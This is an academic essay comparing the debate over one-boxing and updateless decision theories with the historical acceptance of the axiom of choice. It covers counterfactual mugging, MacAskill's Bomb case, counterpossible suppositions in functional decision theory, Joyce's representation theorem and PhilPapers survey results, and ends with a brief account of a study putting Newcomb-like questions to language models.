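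Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, restates the challenge in response to Timothy Williamson's book and answers several objections. He says his point is about deliberation, not motivation, because even someone who always feels moved to do what she ought could ask whether to be guided by what she ought to do or by its rival. He also considers the reply that knowing what one ought to do just is knowing what to do. If this is a factual claim about what "settles" deliberation, he thinks we can invent a rival to "settles" and ask the same question again. If it expresses a practical commitment, then that commitment settles the matter, rather than the fact about what one ought to do.

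Clarke-Doane's answers help with the charge that he has only repeated a familiar point about motivation, but they do less to answer Eklund's point about correctness. He still says that deliberation ends in an intention or something close to it, and an intention can settle what a person will do without being the right one. This is little help to someone who wants to know whether one-boxing is rational, and not merely to make up her mind.

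Seungsoo Lee rejects the starting point of the challenge. In *The Inconsistency of a Normative Pluriverse* (2025), whose abstract is on Lee's PhilPeople page, Lee argues against both Clarke-Doane and Eklund that it is inconsistent to hold that facts about what we ought to do exist alongside rival ought-like facts. If Lee is right, the causal and updateless standards cannot both be correct about what an agent ought to do in the same sense, and anyone who keeps both must treat at least one as an answer to a different question.

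Mathematicians can choose a concept of set for a purpose, but decision theorists who try to choose between the two standards by their usefulness will each measure usefulness by the standard they already hold, because adopting a standard is itself something an agent does. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, a causal decision theorist finds that adopting the updateless standard would cause her to lose $1,000. An updateless agent asks which policy for adopting standards was best before the prediction, and finds that it was to adopt the updateless one. Algebraists and constructivists, by contrast, could agree on what the axiom of choice was useful for without first agreeing whether to accept it.

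## Strange consequences of accepting and of rejecting each principle

Mathematicians kept the axiom of choice even though many people find some of its consequences absurd. They had good reason to, since set theory without the axiom can be just as strange. Updateless principles also recommend choices that look absurd, and their defenders could make the same argument. That argument works only if rejecting these principles has comparably strange consequences.

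### A set with no length

In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali used the axiom of choice to obtain a set of real numbers that has no length. Lebesgue's measure of length is countably additive and does not change when a set slides along the number line, and assigning any length to Vitali's set would contradict these properties.

1. Sort the real numbers into groups, putting two numbers in the same group if their difference is rational. For example, √2 and √2 + 1/3 are in the same group, but √2 and √3 are not. Each group is countable and has members between 0 and 1.
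2. Use the axiom to pick one number between 0 and 1 from each group. Call the set of these numbers V.
3. For each rational number *q* from −1 to 1, slide V along by *q* to make a copy. There are countably many copies, and no two overlap. If they did, two different members of V would differ by a rational number, but V has only one member from each group.
4. The copies together cover every number between 0 and 1, because each such number differs from some member of V by a rational number from −1 to 1. All the copies lie between −1 and 2. Their total length must therefore be at least 1 and at most 3.
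5. Every copy has the same length as V. If that length is zero, the total is zero, and if it is more than zero, the total is infinite. Both are impossible, so V has no length.

Only step 2 needs the axiom, and it does not tell us which numbers are in V.

### One ball into two

Vitali's argument adds up infinitely many lengths, but in three dimensions the problem remains even if we add only finitely many sizes at a time. In 1914 Felix Hausdorff took the surface of a sphere, set aside countably many points, and used the axiom to divide the rest into three pieces. Each piece can be rotated onto either of the others, and also onto the other two combined, so it seems to be both a third and a half of the surface.

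In 1924, Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski built on this result to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, using only rotations and slides, into two balls of the original size. Five pieces are enough, as Blass and Kulshreshtha note. In another version, the pieces form a single ball of any chosen size.

If all five pieces had volumes, their total volume would be that of one ball before the move and two balls after it. So the pieces cannot all have volumes, and the rule that total volume stays the same when objects are moved does not apply to them. Blass and Kulshreshtha therefore call the result an inconvenience, not an inconsistency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it reinforced doubts about the axiom at the time.

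### More groups than numbers

An obvious remedy is to weaken the axiom so that every set of real numbers can have a measure. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that this is possible by constructing a model of ZF in which all sets of real numbers are measurable. The model therefore contains neither Vitali's set nor the pieces of Banach and Tarski's ball. Dependent choice, a weaker form of the axiom, is still true in the model, so much of ordinary analysis still holds. Solovay had to assume that set theory remains consistent if one adds an *inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations on sets.

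But in Solovay's model there are more of Vitali's groups than real numbers. Every real number belongs to exactly one group and no group is empty, so this is like dividing ten people into eleven non-empty teams with nobody on two teams. To see why, suppose we could label each group with a different real number.

1. For any number *c*, consider the set of all real numbers whose group has a label below *c*. Sliding this set by a rational amount leaves it unchanged, because every number stays in its group.
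2. A measurable set with this property contains either almost all real numbers or almost none, where "almost" means ignoring a set of measure zero.
3. As *c* increases, the set switches from almost none to almost all at a single value. Almost all real numbers must therefore belong to a group with exactly that label.
4. Only one group has that label. It is countable, so it has measure zero, which is a contradiction.

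So there are too many groups to label this way. ZF proves that there are at least as many groups as real numbers, so here there are strictly more. Blass and Kulshreshtha call this the *division paradox*, credit it to Sierpiński and Mycielski, and find it as unsettling as the result about the ball. The axiom of choice rules it out, because picking a member of each group gives every group its own number.

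The paradox also follows if every set of real numbers has the *Baire property*, another kind of regularity. Saharon Shelah proved that this is consistent without Solovay's assumption of an inaccessible cardinal, so the paradox remains even for someone who doubts such cardinals.

If we can pick a member of each of these groups, we get a set with no length, but if every set has a length, there are more groups than numbers. Blass and Kulshreshtha quote the conclusion that "we have learned to live with nonmeasurable sets".

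### Counterfactual mugging

Updateless principles usually have no strange consequences. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill worries that an agent who judged choices by its earlier probabilities would order an avocado sandwich because it once expected to prefer avocado, even after learning that it prefers hummus. Abram Demski replied that, by those earlier probabilities, the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" is better than always ordering avocado. The updateless agent therefore orders hummus. Updateless and ordinary choice differ only when what happens in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another.

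Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes such a case. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. If it landed tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it landed heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy of paying** | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| **Policy of refusing** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

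The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. An updateless agent pays, because paying was the better policy before the toss. Causal and evidential decision theorists refuse, because they know how the coin landed and paying can only lose them money. Paying is harder to accept here than in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the traveller was at least rescued because he would pay. This agent gets nothing in return, since Omega would have paid the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

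People who only read about the problem may find it too easy to say that they would pay. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* points out that a reader, unlike the person Omega asks, can still give heads a probability of one half, which makes paying look like a good bet.

The wording also affects people's answers. According to LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, Yudkowsky's view is that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such requests. They could then expect to profit from the policy in the actual world. Nesov notes that the slogan "Rationalists Should Win" could be read as advice to refuse, since whoever pays after tails ends up poorer. The argument from success therefore can't settle this case until we decide whether to count the winnings of people who saw heads.

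### The Bomb case

MacAskill's example is more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out what you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and put nothing in it if she predicted you would take Left. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect your reputation or any later prediction.

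Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking Left, because if your decision procedure chose Left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen it too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic requirement he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which is that an agent who is certain about the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff.

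Defenders reply that MacAskill is judging the policy by its one bad result. A policy of taking Left leads to death once in a trillion trillion cases and otherwise costs nothing, while a policy of taking Right always costs $100. If death were as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker's case, the policy of taking Left would have an expected cost of a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. On this view, the agent facing the bomb resembles a gambler who has lost a bet at excellent odds. Unlike the gambler, however, the agent can still avoid the loss by paying $100.

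Demski also argues that a decision problem should specify precisely how agents are put into it, so that one can assess how each kind of agent does overall. The original Bomb case is incomplete by this standard because it does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The simulation then takes Left, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent pays the $100 to take Right.

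The original description of the case does not specify whether the simulation sees a bomb. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* fills this gap by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. An updateless agent then takes Left and burns, so filling the gap does not help defenders avoid the strange verdict.

If the predictor were perfect, agents who take Left would be safe, because they could never see the bomb. Demski counts in a theory's favour that agents who follow it make bad situations impossible. A correspondent in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) likewise thinks the trouble is how people formalise problems with very good predictors, and expects game theorists to get the right answer once someone specifies the details. But MacAskill's predictor is not perfect,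 so his case is consistent. Schwarz gave a similar answer when a reader called his examples impossible. He added that he prefers to test a theory by its results across many decision problems, however they came about, but admitted that he could not prove this test is better.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 post, defends the policy with a more familiar case. It compares the predictor to an extortionist who encrypts a company's data only if he expects it to pay a ransom. A company that never pays will lose its data if he misjudges it, but its policy usually deters him. The post concludes that critics judge the choice by its outcome in that one case, while defenders judge the policy as a whole, and that the word "rational" does not settle which is correct.

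This comparison gives the predictor a motive that MacAskill's predictor lacks. It also allows some ordinary reasons for refusing, since a real company may face other extortionists who know its record. MacAskill excluded such reasons by making his agent the last person in the universe.

### The price of refusing

Agents who update also face strange consequences. Like the traveller in the desert, a causal decision theorist who hears of Omega's plan before the coin toss would pay to bind herself. If she cares only about expected money, she would pay up to $4,950 for a device that forces her to hand over $100 after tails and that she cannot later disable. She would thus pay to remove an option that she knows she will later consider best.

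MacAskill can accept this because he assesses dispositions separately from acts, but *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* objects that separating them does not help in situations nobody foresaw. If the agent first hears of Omega after the coin has landed tails, it is too late to acquire a disposition that would have benefited the agent if the coin had landed heads.

The disadvantage of updating is clearer when Omega makes the same offer after either result. It asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent who would pay after either result is certain to gain $9,900. One who updates would refuse after either result, because paying never affects what she would have done after the other one, so she is certain to gain nothing. She cannot object that the updateless agent sacrifices money for someone who does not exist,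 since the actual agent ends up richer however the coin lands. She can still reply, as Lewis did about Newcomb's problem, that Omega is rewarding irrationality.

That reply does not apply to a 2021 example by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, which *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate.

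A causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed. The seller predicted that she would buy at most one box, so she must think at least one box is at least 50% likely to contain $3. That box looks worth $1.50 or more, so she buys it. But a box that she buys has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so on average she gets $0.75 for her dollar. Reconsidering does not help, because at least one box always looks like a bargain. Anyone can avoid the loss by buying nothing, so the seller is not rewarding irrational people.

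This example counts against causal decision theory, but it does not favour updateless principles over evidential decision theory. An evidential decision theorist would treat buying the box as evidence that it is empty, so she keeps her dollar.

### Strange sets and strange choices

Both disputes show that an odd consequence is not enough to refute a principle, because the alternatives may have odd consequences too. But the oddities of the axiom of choice are much easier to accept. Solovay showed, under the same assumption as before, that ZFC is consistent with the claim that every definable set of real numbers has a measure. So no explicitly defined set can be proved in ZFC to lack a measure. In Gödel's constructible universe, some formula does define such a set, but ZFC does not prove that every set belongs to that universe.

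Nobody has to handle a nonmeasurable set in practice. A real ball consists of finitely many atoms, so nobody can cut it into Banach and Tarski's pieces, and their theorem has never harmed anyone. Analysts can avoid such sets with little loss by stating their theorems only for measurable ones. But an agent who faces Omega or the bomb has to act, so a decision theory must recommend an action, and an agent who follows functional decision theory in the Bomb case dies.

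Defenders can answer that such cases almost never arise. By MacAskill's own figures, an agent who would take Left has one chance in a trillion trillion of facing the bomb. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* adds that someone who encountered something so improbable should doubt their assumptions about the predictor.

These doubts help an ordinary agent more than an updateless one. Suppose the prior probability is one in a billion that the story about the predictor is false and the bomb is in Left whatever the agent does. An agent who updates on seeing the bomb will consider this by far the most likely explanation, but an updateless agent still uses the prior probability. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, this possibility adds only a tenth of a cent to the expected cost of a policy of taking Left, which remains far below $100. So the updateless agent takes Left,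 even though the predictor probably never examined it.

Defenders also can't appeal to rarity in counterfactual mugging, where half of those who would pay lose $100. In another case, from Schwarz, the bad result is the normal one. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists and they will make him miserable. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which people who follow the theory do better here. A defender can reply that more of them exist, but a man deciding whether to have children has little reason to care about that.

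Defenders could instead give up part of the principle, as the Paris analysts did when they accepted only weaker forms of choice. Gauthier's later view, which rules out carrying out failed threats, would restrict the principle in this way. An agent who sees tails would keep its $100, because paying would leave it worse off than if it had never adopted the policy. An agent who sees the bomb would take Right for the same reason. The drawback is that Omega will predict the refusal and pay nothing after heads.

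## Whether decision theory has a precise principle, a neutral core and users who need it

The Paris analysts could settle on a weaker form of the axiom of choice because they could see what they were giving up. Zermelo's axiom is one sentence about sets and functions, so anyone can check whether a proof uses it. This precision helped the axiom win acceptance. It also helped that critics and supporters shared the rest of set theory, and that algebraists wanted theorems they could not prove without the axiom. One-boxing and updateless principles only partly meet these three conditions.

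### Supposing a false output

Because the axiom of choice was precise, mathematicians could determine how it related to other results. Sierpiński identified where the proofs of known theorems used it, and Blass proved that it follows from the statement that every vector space has a basis. Nobody can yet do the same for functional decision theory, because Yudkowsky and Soares leave one of its central operations undefined.

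Causal decision theorists take a well-developed version of this operation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They represent a problem as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To evaluate an act, they set the act's variable to a chosen value, recalculate everything downstream of it and leave the rest unchanged. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) applies the method to the smoking lesion. Each variable has an equation that determines it from its causes. To suppose that an agent smokes, one deletes the equation for smoking and puts the fixed value into the other equations. The lesion does not change, because it is not downstream of smoking.

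When comparing options, a functional decision theorist varies the output of the agent's decision procedure instead of the act. But the procedure is a mathematical function, so if it outputs "one-box" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose that the procedure outputs "two-box" for that same input, which is mathematically impossible. Philosophers call this a *counterpossible* supposition.

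Yudkowsky and Soares first write their theory with an operator called "true":

FDT\*(P, x) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = *a*))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what it has observed and V for the value of the outcome, and E is the expected value. The operator is supposed to revise P so that it describes how things would be if the procedure's output were *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is not clear how to define such an operator. They therefore give a second formula, which uses Pearl's operator "do" and a graph G:

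FDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

The graph has to show how a change in the procedure's output would affect everything else, including other people's predictions of it.

Once someone supplies the graph, the theory gives exact answers. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish an agent's secret, costing the agent $1,000,000, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting payment from an agent that would refuse. An agent that would refuse then loses $900 on average, while one that would pay always loses $1,000, so the theory recommends refusing. If her error rate were above 0.1%, the theory would recommend paying.

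But there is no general method for drawing the graph. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call finding a similar method for their kind of dependence "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

Simple arithmetic shows why this is hard. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336, it is unclear what 6289 + 1048 would be. It could stay at 7337, its actual value, or it could become 7338, which would keep the rule that adding 1 to a number in a sum adds 1 to the total. Each answer preserves some truths of arithmetic and gives up others, and nothing in the supposition favours either.

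Schwarz points out that the same question arises for decisions. Suppose the procedure actually outputs one act for problem P and another for a different problem, P′. When an agent supposes a different output for P, should it keep the output for P′ fixed? If not, the theory will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another. Two people who apply the theory to the same case could then disagree about its advice without either making a mistake, a difficulty Sierpiński did not have with the axiom of choice.

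### Attempts to close the gap

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation probably leads to a contradiction. People are also fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and working out what follows. An agent would need to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor would have responded to a different output.

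The comparison with mathematicians is not entirely convincing. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician can treat both possibilities as open. An agent that follows functional decision theory can be nearly certain that it one-boxes, but it still has to imagine two-boxing.

When mathematicians suppose something they know to be false, they usually want to derive a contradiction. Schwarz gives the example of the proof that there is no largest prime, which starts by supposing that there is one. In such proofs, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the supposition. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the procedure outputs "one-box", then supposing that it outputs "two-box" would imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains $1,000,000 and that it contains a round square. An agent that reasoned this way could not compare its options.

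Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already found a similar obstacle for updateless decision theory. They wanted to calculate the expected utility of a policy given that the agent's procedure outputs that policy. If the procedure actually outputs another policy, that condition has probability zero. The usual formula for conditional probability divides by this probability, so it gives no answer. They asked which laws of logic fail in the supposed situation and how their failure affects other statements, but they were not sure these questions are meaningful.

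A decision theory could avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision procedure, something an agent could do. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this because the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the agent's actual procedure. For the change to affect what is in the boxes, the agent would have to imagine the predictor predicting as if the actual procedure behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

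Schwarz suggests that the agent should suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses this act in this problem". This is an ordinary supposition, because some possible agents do choose the act. He does not see why Yudkowsky and Soares avoid it. It seems to work well when a predictor has examined the agent, because the agent's character then influenced the prediction. It may work less well in other cases that Yudkowsky and Soares want their theory to cover, such as two people on opposite sides of the universe who happen to reason alike. Supposing that one of them had a different character gives no obvious reason to suppose that the other did too.

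Work from 2026 deals with related problems, but there appears to be no generally accepted definition of the missing operation. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* includes a condition that any definition should probably meet: setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway should change nothing else. For an agent whose procedure outputs "one-box", this settles what to suppose about one-boxing but not about two-boxing, which is impossible for that agent but still has to be compared with one-boxing.

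*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) explains that choosing an act and choosing the output of a function are equivalent when the function has only one relevant instance. This is why causal and functional decision theorists both smoke in the smoking lesion problem. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model contains a second instance. The explanation is clear once someone has identified the relevant instances, but identifying them is much of what a method for drawing the graph would have to do. The paper also requires any viable theory to work for real problems without fantastic elements, where a predictor's model is unlikely to be an exact copy.

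Another paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), approaches the problem from machine learning. It argues that causal and evidential decision theorists both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem, which it uses as an example. If a learning agent can do well in such problems without assuming false mathematics, engineers may not need the missing definition, but philosophers who want to know what the theory recommends in a new case still would.

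Causal decision theory is not perfectly precise either. Schwarz, who defends it and thinks two-boxing is clearly right, writes that his one worry is how to spell it out. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the early state of the universe together fix every act. If you had acted differently, either the early state would have been different or some law would have failed. Many philosophers think either answer causes trouble for causal decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that a deterministic agent can take only one act, so a causal decision theorist also has to imagine something that could not happen.

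Functional decision theory is still the vaguer of the two. Causal decision theorists disagree about unusual cases, but they have a worked-out method for ordinary ones and know what it recommends in Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theorists have to rely on judgement whenever a predictor's reasoning only partly resembles the agent's, which is probably the most common case outside philosophy.

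### Joyce's theorem as common ground

Critics and supporters of the axiom of choice shared ZF, which neither proves nor refutes the axiom if ZF is consistent. Decision theory's nearest counterpart to ZF is a theorem Joyce proved in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*.

It is a *representation theorem*, which starts from conditions on an agent's preferences. A typical condition is that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem shows that an agent who meets all the conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Joyce's version also covers preferences and judgements of likelihood that the agent has on the supposition that something is true. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, leaving out the agent's observations, such an agent ranks acts by

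EU(*a*) = the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*a* ↪ *o*) × U(*o*)

U(*o*) is the utility of the outcome, and P(*a* ↪ *o*) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does *a*. The theorem does not determine how to make this supposition, so evidential and causal decision theorists can use the same sum with different probabilities. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, Joyce concludes that the two theories share their "core accounts of valuing" and differ about the perspective from which an agent should evaluate its acts.

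This is quite like the relation between ZF and the axiom of choice. The shared conditions neither require one-boxing nor forbid it, so both sides can accept them. They also settle much without the disputed part. Yudkowsky and Soares show that causal, evidential and functional decision theory agree whenever an act is correlated only with things it causes. A person choosing between two routes to the station normally has no reason to think anyone has predicted the choice or that it is a symptom of anything. All three theories then recommend the same route, much as mathematicians on both sides accept what ZF proves.

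Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the theorem applies to their theory too, because it differs from causal decision theory only in how the agent makes suppositions. Schwarz doubts this for two reasons.

- The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when it supposes something. An agent that supposes a false output presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But some of these axioms logically imply that the supposition is false. The agent would then be certain of some statements without being certain of what follows from them, and its revised beliefs would not be probabilities in the usual sense.
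- When an agent supposes that it does an act, it should be certain that it does the act. In the blackmail case, supposing that the theory recommends refusing makes it likely that the blackmailer never approaches the agent. The agent then has no demand to refuse, so the act does not take place.

Schwarz says that these two problems already contradict the first two points in Joyce's statement of the theorem, and that it would help if Yudkowsky and Soares offered a representation theorem of their own. Until someone does, Joyce's theorem gives a neutral core for the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists, but not clearly for the one about functional decision theory. In set theory, by contrast, Gödel's and Cohen's proofs covered both sides of the dispute over the axiom of choice.

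### What each principle changes

The axiom of choice was also safe to adopt in a way that a principle of decision theory cannot be, because it does not affect what mathematicians can prove about whole numbers. If ZFC proves a statement of arithmetic, such as Goldbach's conjecture, then ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, proves it too.

1. Take any universe of sets that satisfies ZF. Gödel's constructible universe inside it satisfies ZFC, so the conjecture is true there.
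2. As Blass and Kulshreshtha note, the constructible universe has the same ordinals as the universe that contains it. The natural numbers are the finite ordinals, so both universes have the same natural numbers, with the same addition and multiplication.
3. The conjecture is only about natural numbers, so it is also true in the larger universe.
4. This applies to every universe that satisfies ZF. A statement that is true in all of them has a proof in ZF, by a theorem that Gödel published in 1930.

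The same argument works for any statement about the natural numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and logic. Logicians say that ZFC is *conservative* over ZF for arithmetic, meaning that every such statement provable with the axiom of choice is also provable without it, though the axiom may make the proof much easier. Lebesgue and Hadamard could therefore disagree about the axiom without having to disagree about the result of any calculation.

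Someone who moves from causal to functional decision theory acts differently. She gives up $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and, in Parfit's hitchhiker, pays the driver after reaching the city. The change is conservative in the sense that the theories agree in ordinary cases, but only the cases where they disagree give her a reason to switch. Mathematicians could try out the axiom of choice, learn which theorems it gave them and still trust all their arithmetic if they later gave it up. An agent who tries out an updateless principle in the Bomb case takes the box with the bomb and dies, so she cannot reconsider.

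### Who needs one-boxing

Algebraists needed some form of the axiom of choice to prove that every field has an algebraic closure, a theorem they wanted for their own work. The corresponding users of one-boxing would be people who need it to get something they want.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest groups of voters as one example. Ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. If they all know that they follow causal decision theory, they will not vote unless they already expect the others to. Functional decision theorists see that the others are reasoning in the same way, so they vote. The causal decision theorists lack only confidence in one another, because anyone who is sure that the other nine will vote gains $999,000 by voting too. A conversation beforehand might give them that confidence, so they have a use for the principle only if they cannot talk.

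Another example is a person who values being fit at $1,000,000 and skipping each visit to the gym at $1,000. A causal decision theorist thinks that going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for going next week, so she stays at home. A functional decision theorist will reason the same way next week, so she treats the two decisions as one and goes. In real life, going today also helps to form a habit, which is an ordinary causal reason to go, and people can hire a trainer. Neither example shows a need as strict as the algebraists'.

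Designers of AI systems are the most promising users of decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that computer programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. They expect AI systems to face problems like Newcomb's frequently, in dealings with one another and with programmers who act on predictions of what the systems will do. A designer who expects this has a reason to avoid building a system that two-boxes.

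However, she has this reason whichever decision theory is true. Suppose she will build a machine, and a predictor who is 99% accurate will then examine it and fill the boxes. Building a machine is itself an act, and the rival theories all recommend building the same machine.

- On causal decision theory, her design will influence the prediction, so she should build a one-boxing machine.
- On evidential decision theory, building a one-boxing machine is good evidence that the opaque box will be full, so she should build it.
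- On an updateless principle, building a one-boxing machine is part of the best policy, so again she should build it.

If every designer of AI systems adopted one-boxing, this would therefore not show which theory is true, because they would have done so under any of the three theories.

The theories do recommend different designs if the predictor studied the designer and filled the boxes before she built the machine. A causal decision theorist would then build a machine that two-boxes, as she would herself. The theories also disagree about a machine that will meet copies of an older system. A causal decision theorist would design it to cooperate with copies of itself made after the redesign, but to ignore its similarity to copies made before. A designer who follows an updateless principle would not make that exception. We could tell from a designer's choice in these cases which theory she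 accepts, but not whether she is right to accept it.

The agreement also depends on how often predictors appear. Schwarz would let his machine two-box because he expects such predictors to be very rare. A designer who expects frequent predictions can share his decision theory but build a different machine.

The argument depends on the difference between a standard for judging acts and a procedure for producing them. A person can judge a chess move by whether it leads to a win and still play by rules of thumb, because nobody can calculate most games to the end. The argument does not depend on a difference between machines and people, so it does not conflict with the objection that a good decision inside a computer should also be a good decision inside a brain, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a calculator and a person.

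Steinitz needed the axiom as a premise, whereas the designer needs a machine that behaves in a certain way. She can use a theory on which that behaviour is irrational to argue for building the machine. Her need could make one-boxing common, as the algebraists' need made the axiom common, but it gives philosophers much less reason to change their minds.

### What philosophers and language models answer

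Surveys show little movement towards one-boxing so far. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and again in 2020. They report on the second survey, which put 100 questions to about 2,000 philosophers, in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). The 2009 figures below come from the blog post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*. The 2020 figures come from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* and, for specialists, from another post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

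| Group | People | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Philosophy undergraduates, 2009** | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% |
| **Philosophy faculty, 2009** | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% |
| **Decision theorists, 2009** | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% |
| **Philosophers, 2020** | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| **Decision theorists, 2020** | 48 | 21% | 73% |

Opinion on one-boxing and two-boxing hardly changed between 2009 and 2020 at similar departments. Among the 2009 faculty who chose one of the two answers, about 60% chose two boxes. In 2020, at departments similar to those in the first survey, 43% chose two boxes and 28% chose one, so about 61% of those who took a side chose two boxes. The ten-point rise in one-boxing in the table is not good evidence of a shift among philosophers, because the 2009 percentages include people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough, and the 2020 percentages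 leave them out. The second survey also covered a wider range of departments.

Decision theorists favour two boxes much more strongly than other philosophers do. In the breakdown by field in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, only specialists in aesthetics and in Greek and Roman philosophy preferred one box. Philosophers of mathematics were almost evenly divided, 32% for one box and 37% for two, but only 19 answered, and most of the other groups were also small.

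This is roughly the opposite of what happened with the axiom of choice, where the algebraists who used it most were its keenest supporters. If decision theorists correspond to the algebraists, one-boxing is doing badly. But they may be more like the analysts and logicians who examined the axiom's foundations. The algebraists' counterparts would then be engineers and others who might use the principle, and Bourget and Chalmers surveyed only philosophers.

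It is also hard to tell why specialists prefer two boxes. They may have learned better arguments, or people who find causal reasoning attractive may be more likely to become decision theorists. The LessWrong community shows how much local discussion can matter. In its 2012 survey, 61.4% of respondents chose one box and 6.6% chose two. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, whose author would take one box, notes that almost everything posted there about decision theory had argued for or assumed one-boxing. Van der Waerden's readers likewise wanted the version of algebra they had grown up with.

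The surveys do not measure support for updateless principles, because evidential decision theorists also choose one box in Newcomb's problem. When Schwarz taught the problem to undergraduates, he noticed that few of those who chose one box reasoned like evidential decision theorists. The one-boxing students argued that committing to one box would make the million likely, and after some discussion many agreed that this also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent. Some people who choose one box in a survey may therefore be endorsing only committing to one box in advance, which causal decision theorists would also do.

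Researchers have also begun to put such questions to language models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some ask for an attitude, for example whether one of two exact copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when neither sees the other's choice first. Others test reasoning, such as whether someone about to face the transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask. The study measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time.

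A high score on this measure does not show which answers the models give, because two consistent one-boxers match as well as two consistent two-boxers. The study's main finding is that signals of similarity can lead models to cooperate. An evidential or functional decision theorist would also cooperate with a sufficiently similar partner, while a selfish causal decision theorist in a single game would not. But a model could cooperate for simpler reasons, such as training on text that tends to praise cooperation. Even if most models chose one box, their answers would be hard to treat as independent support for one-boxing, since the models learn from writing in which people have already argued for both sides.
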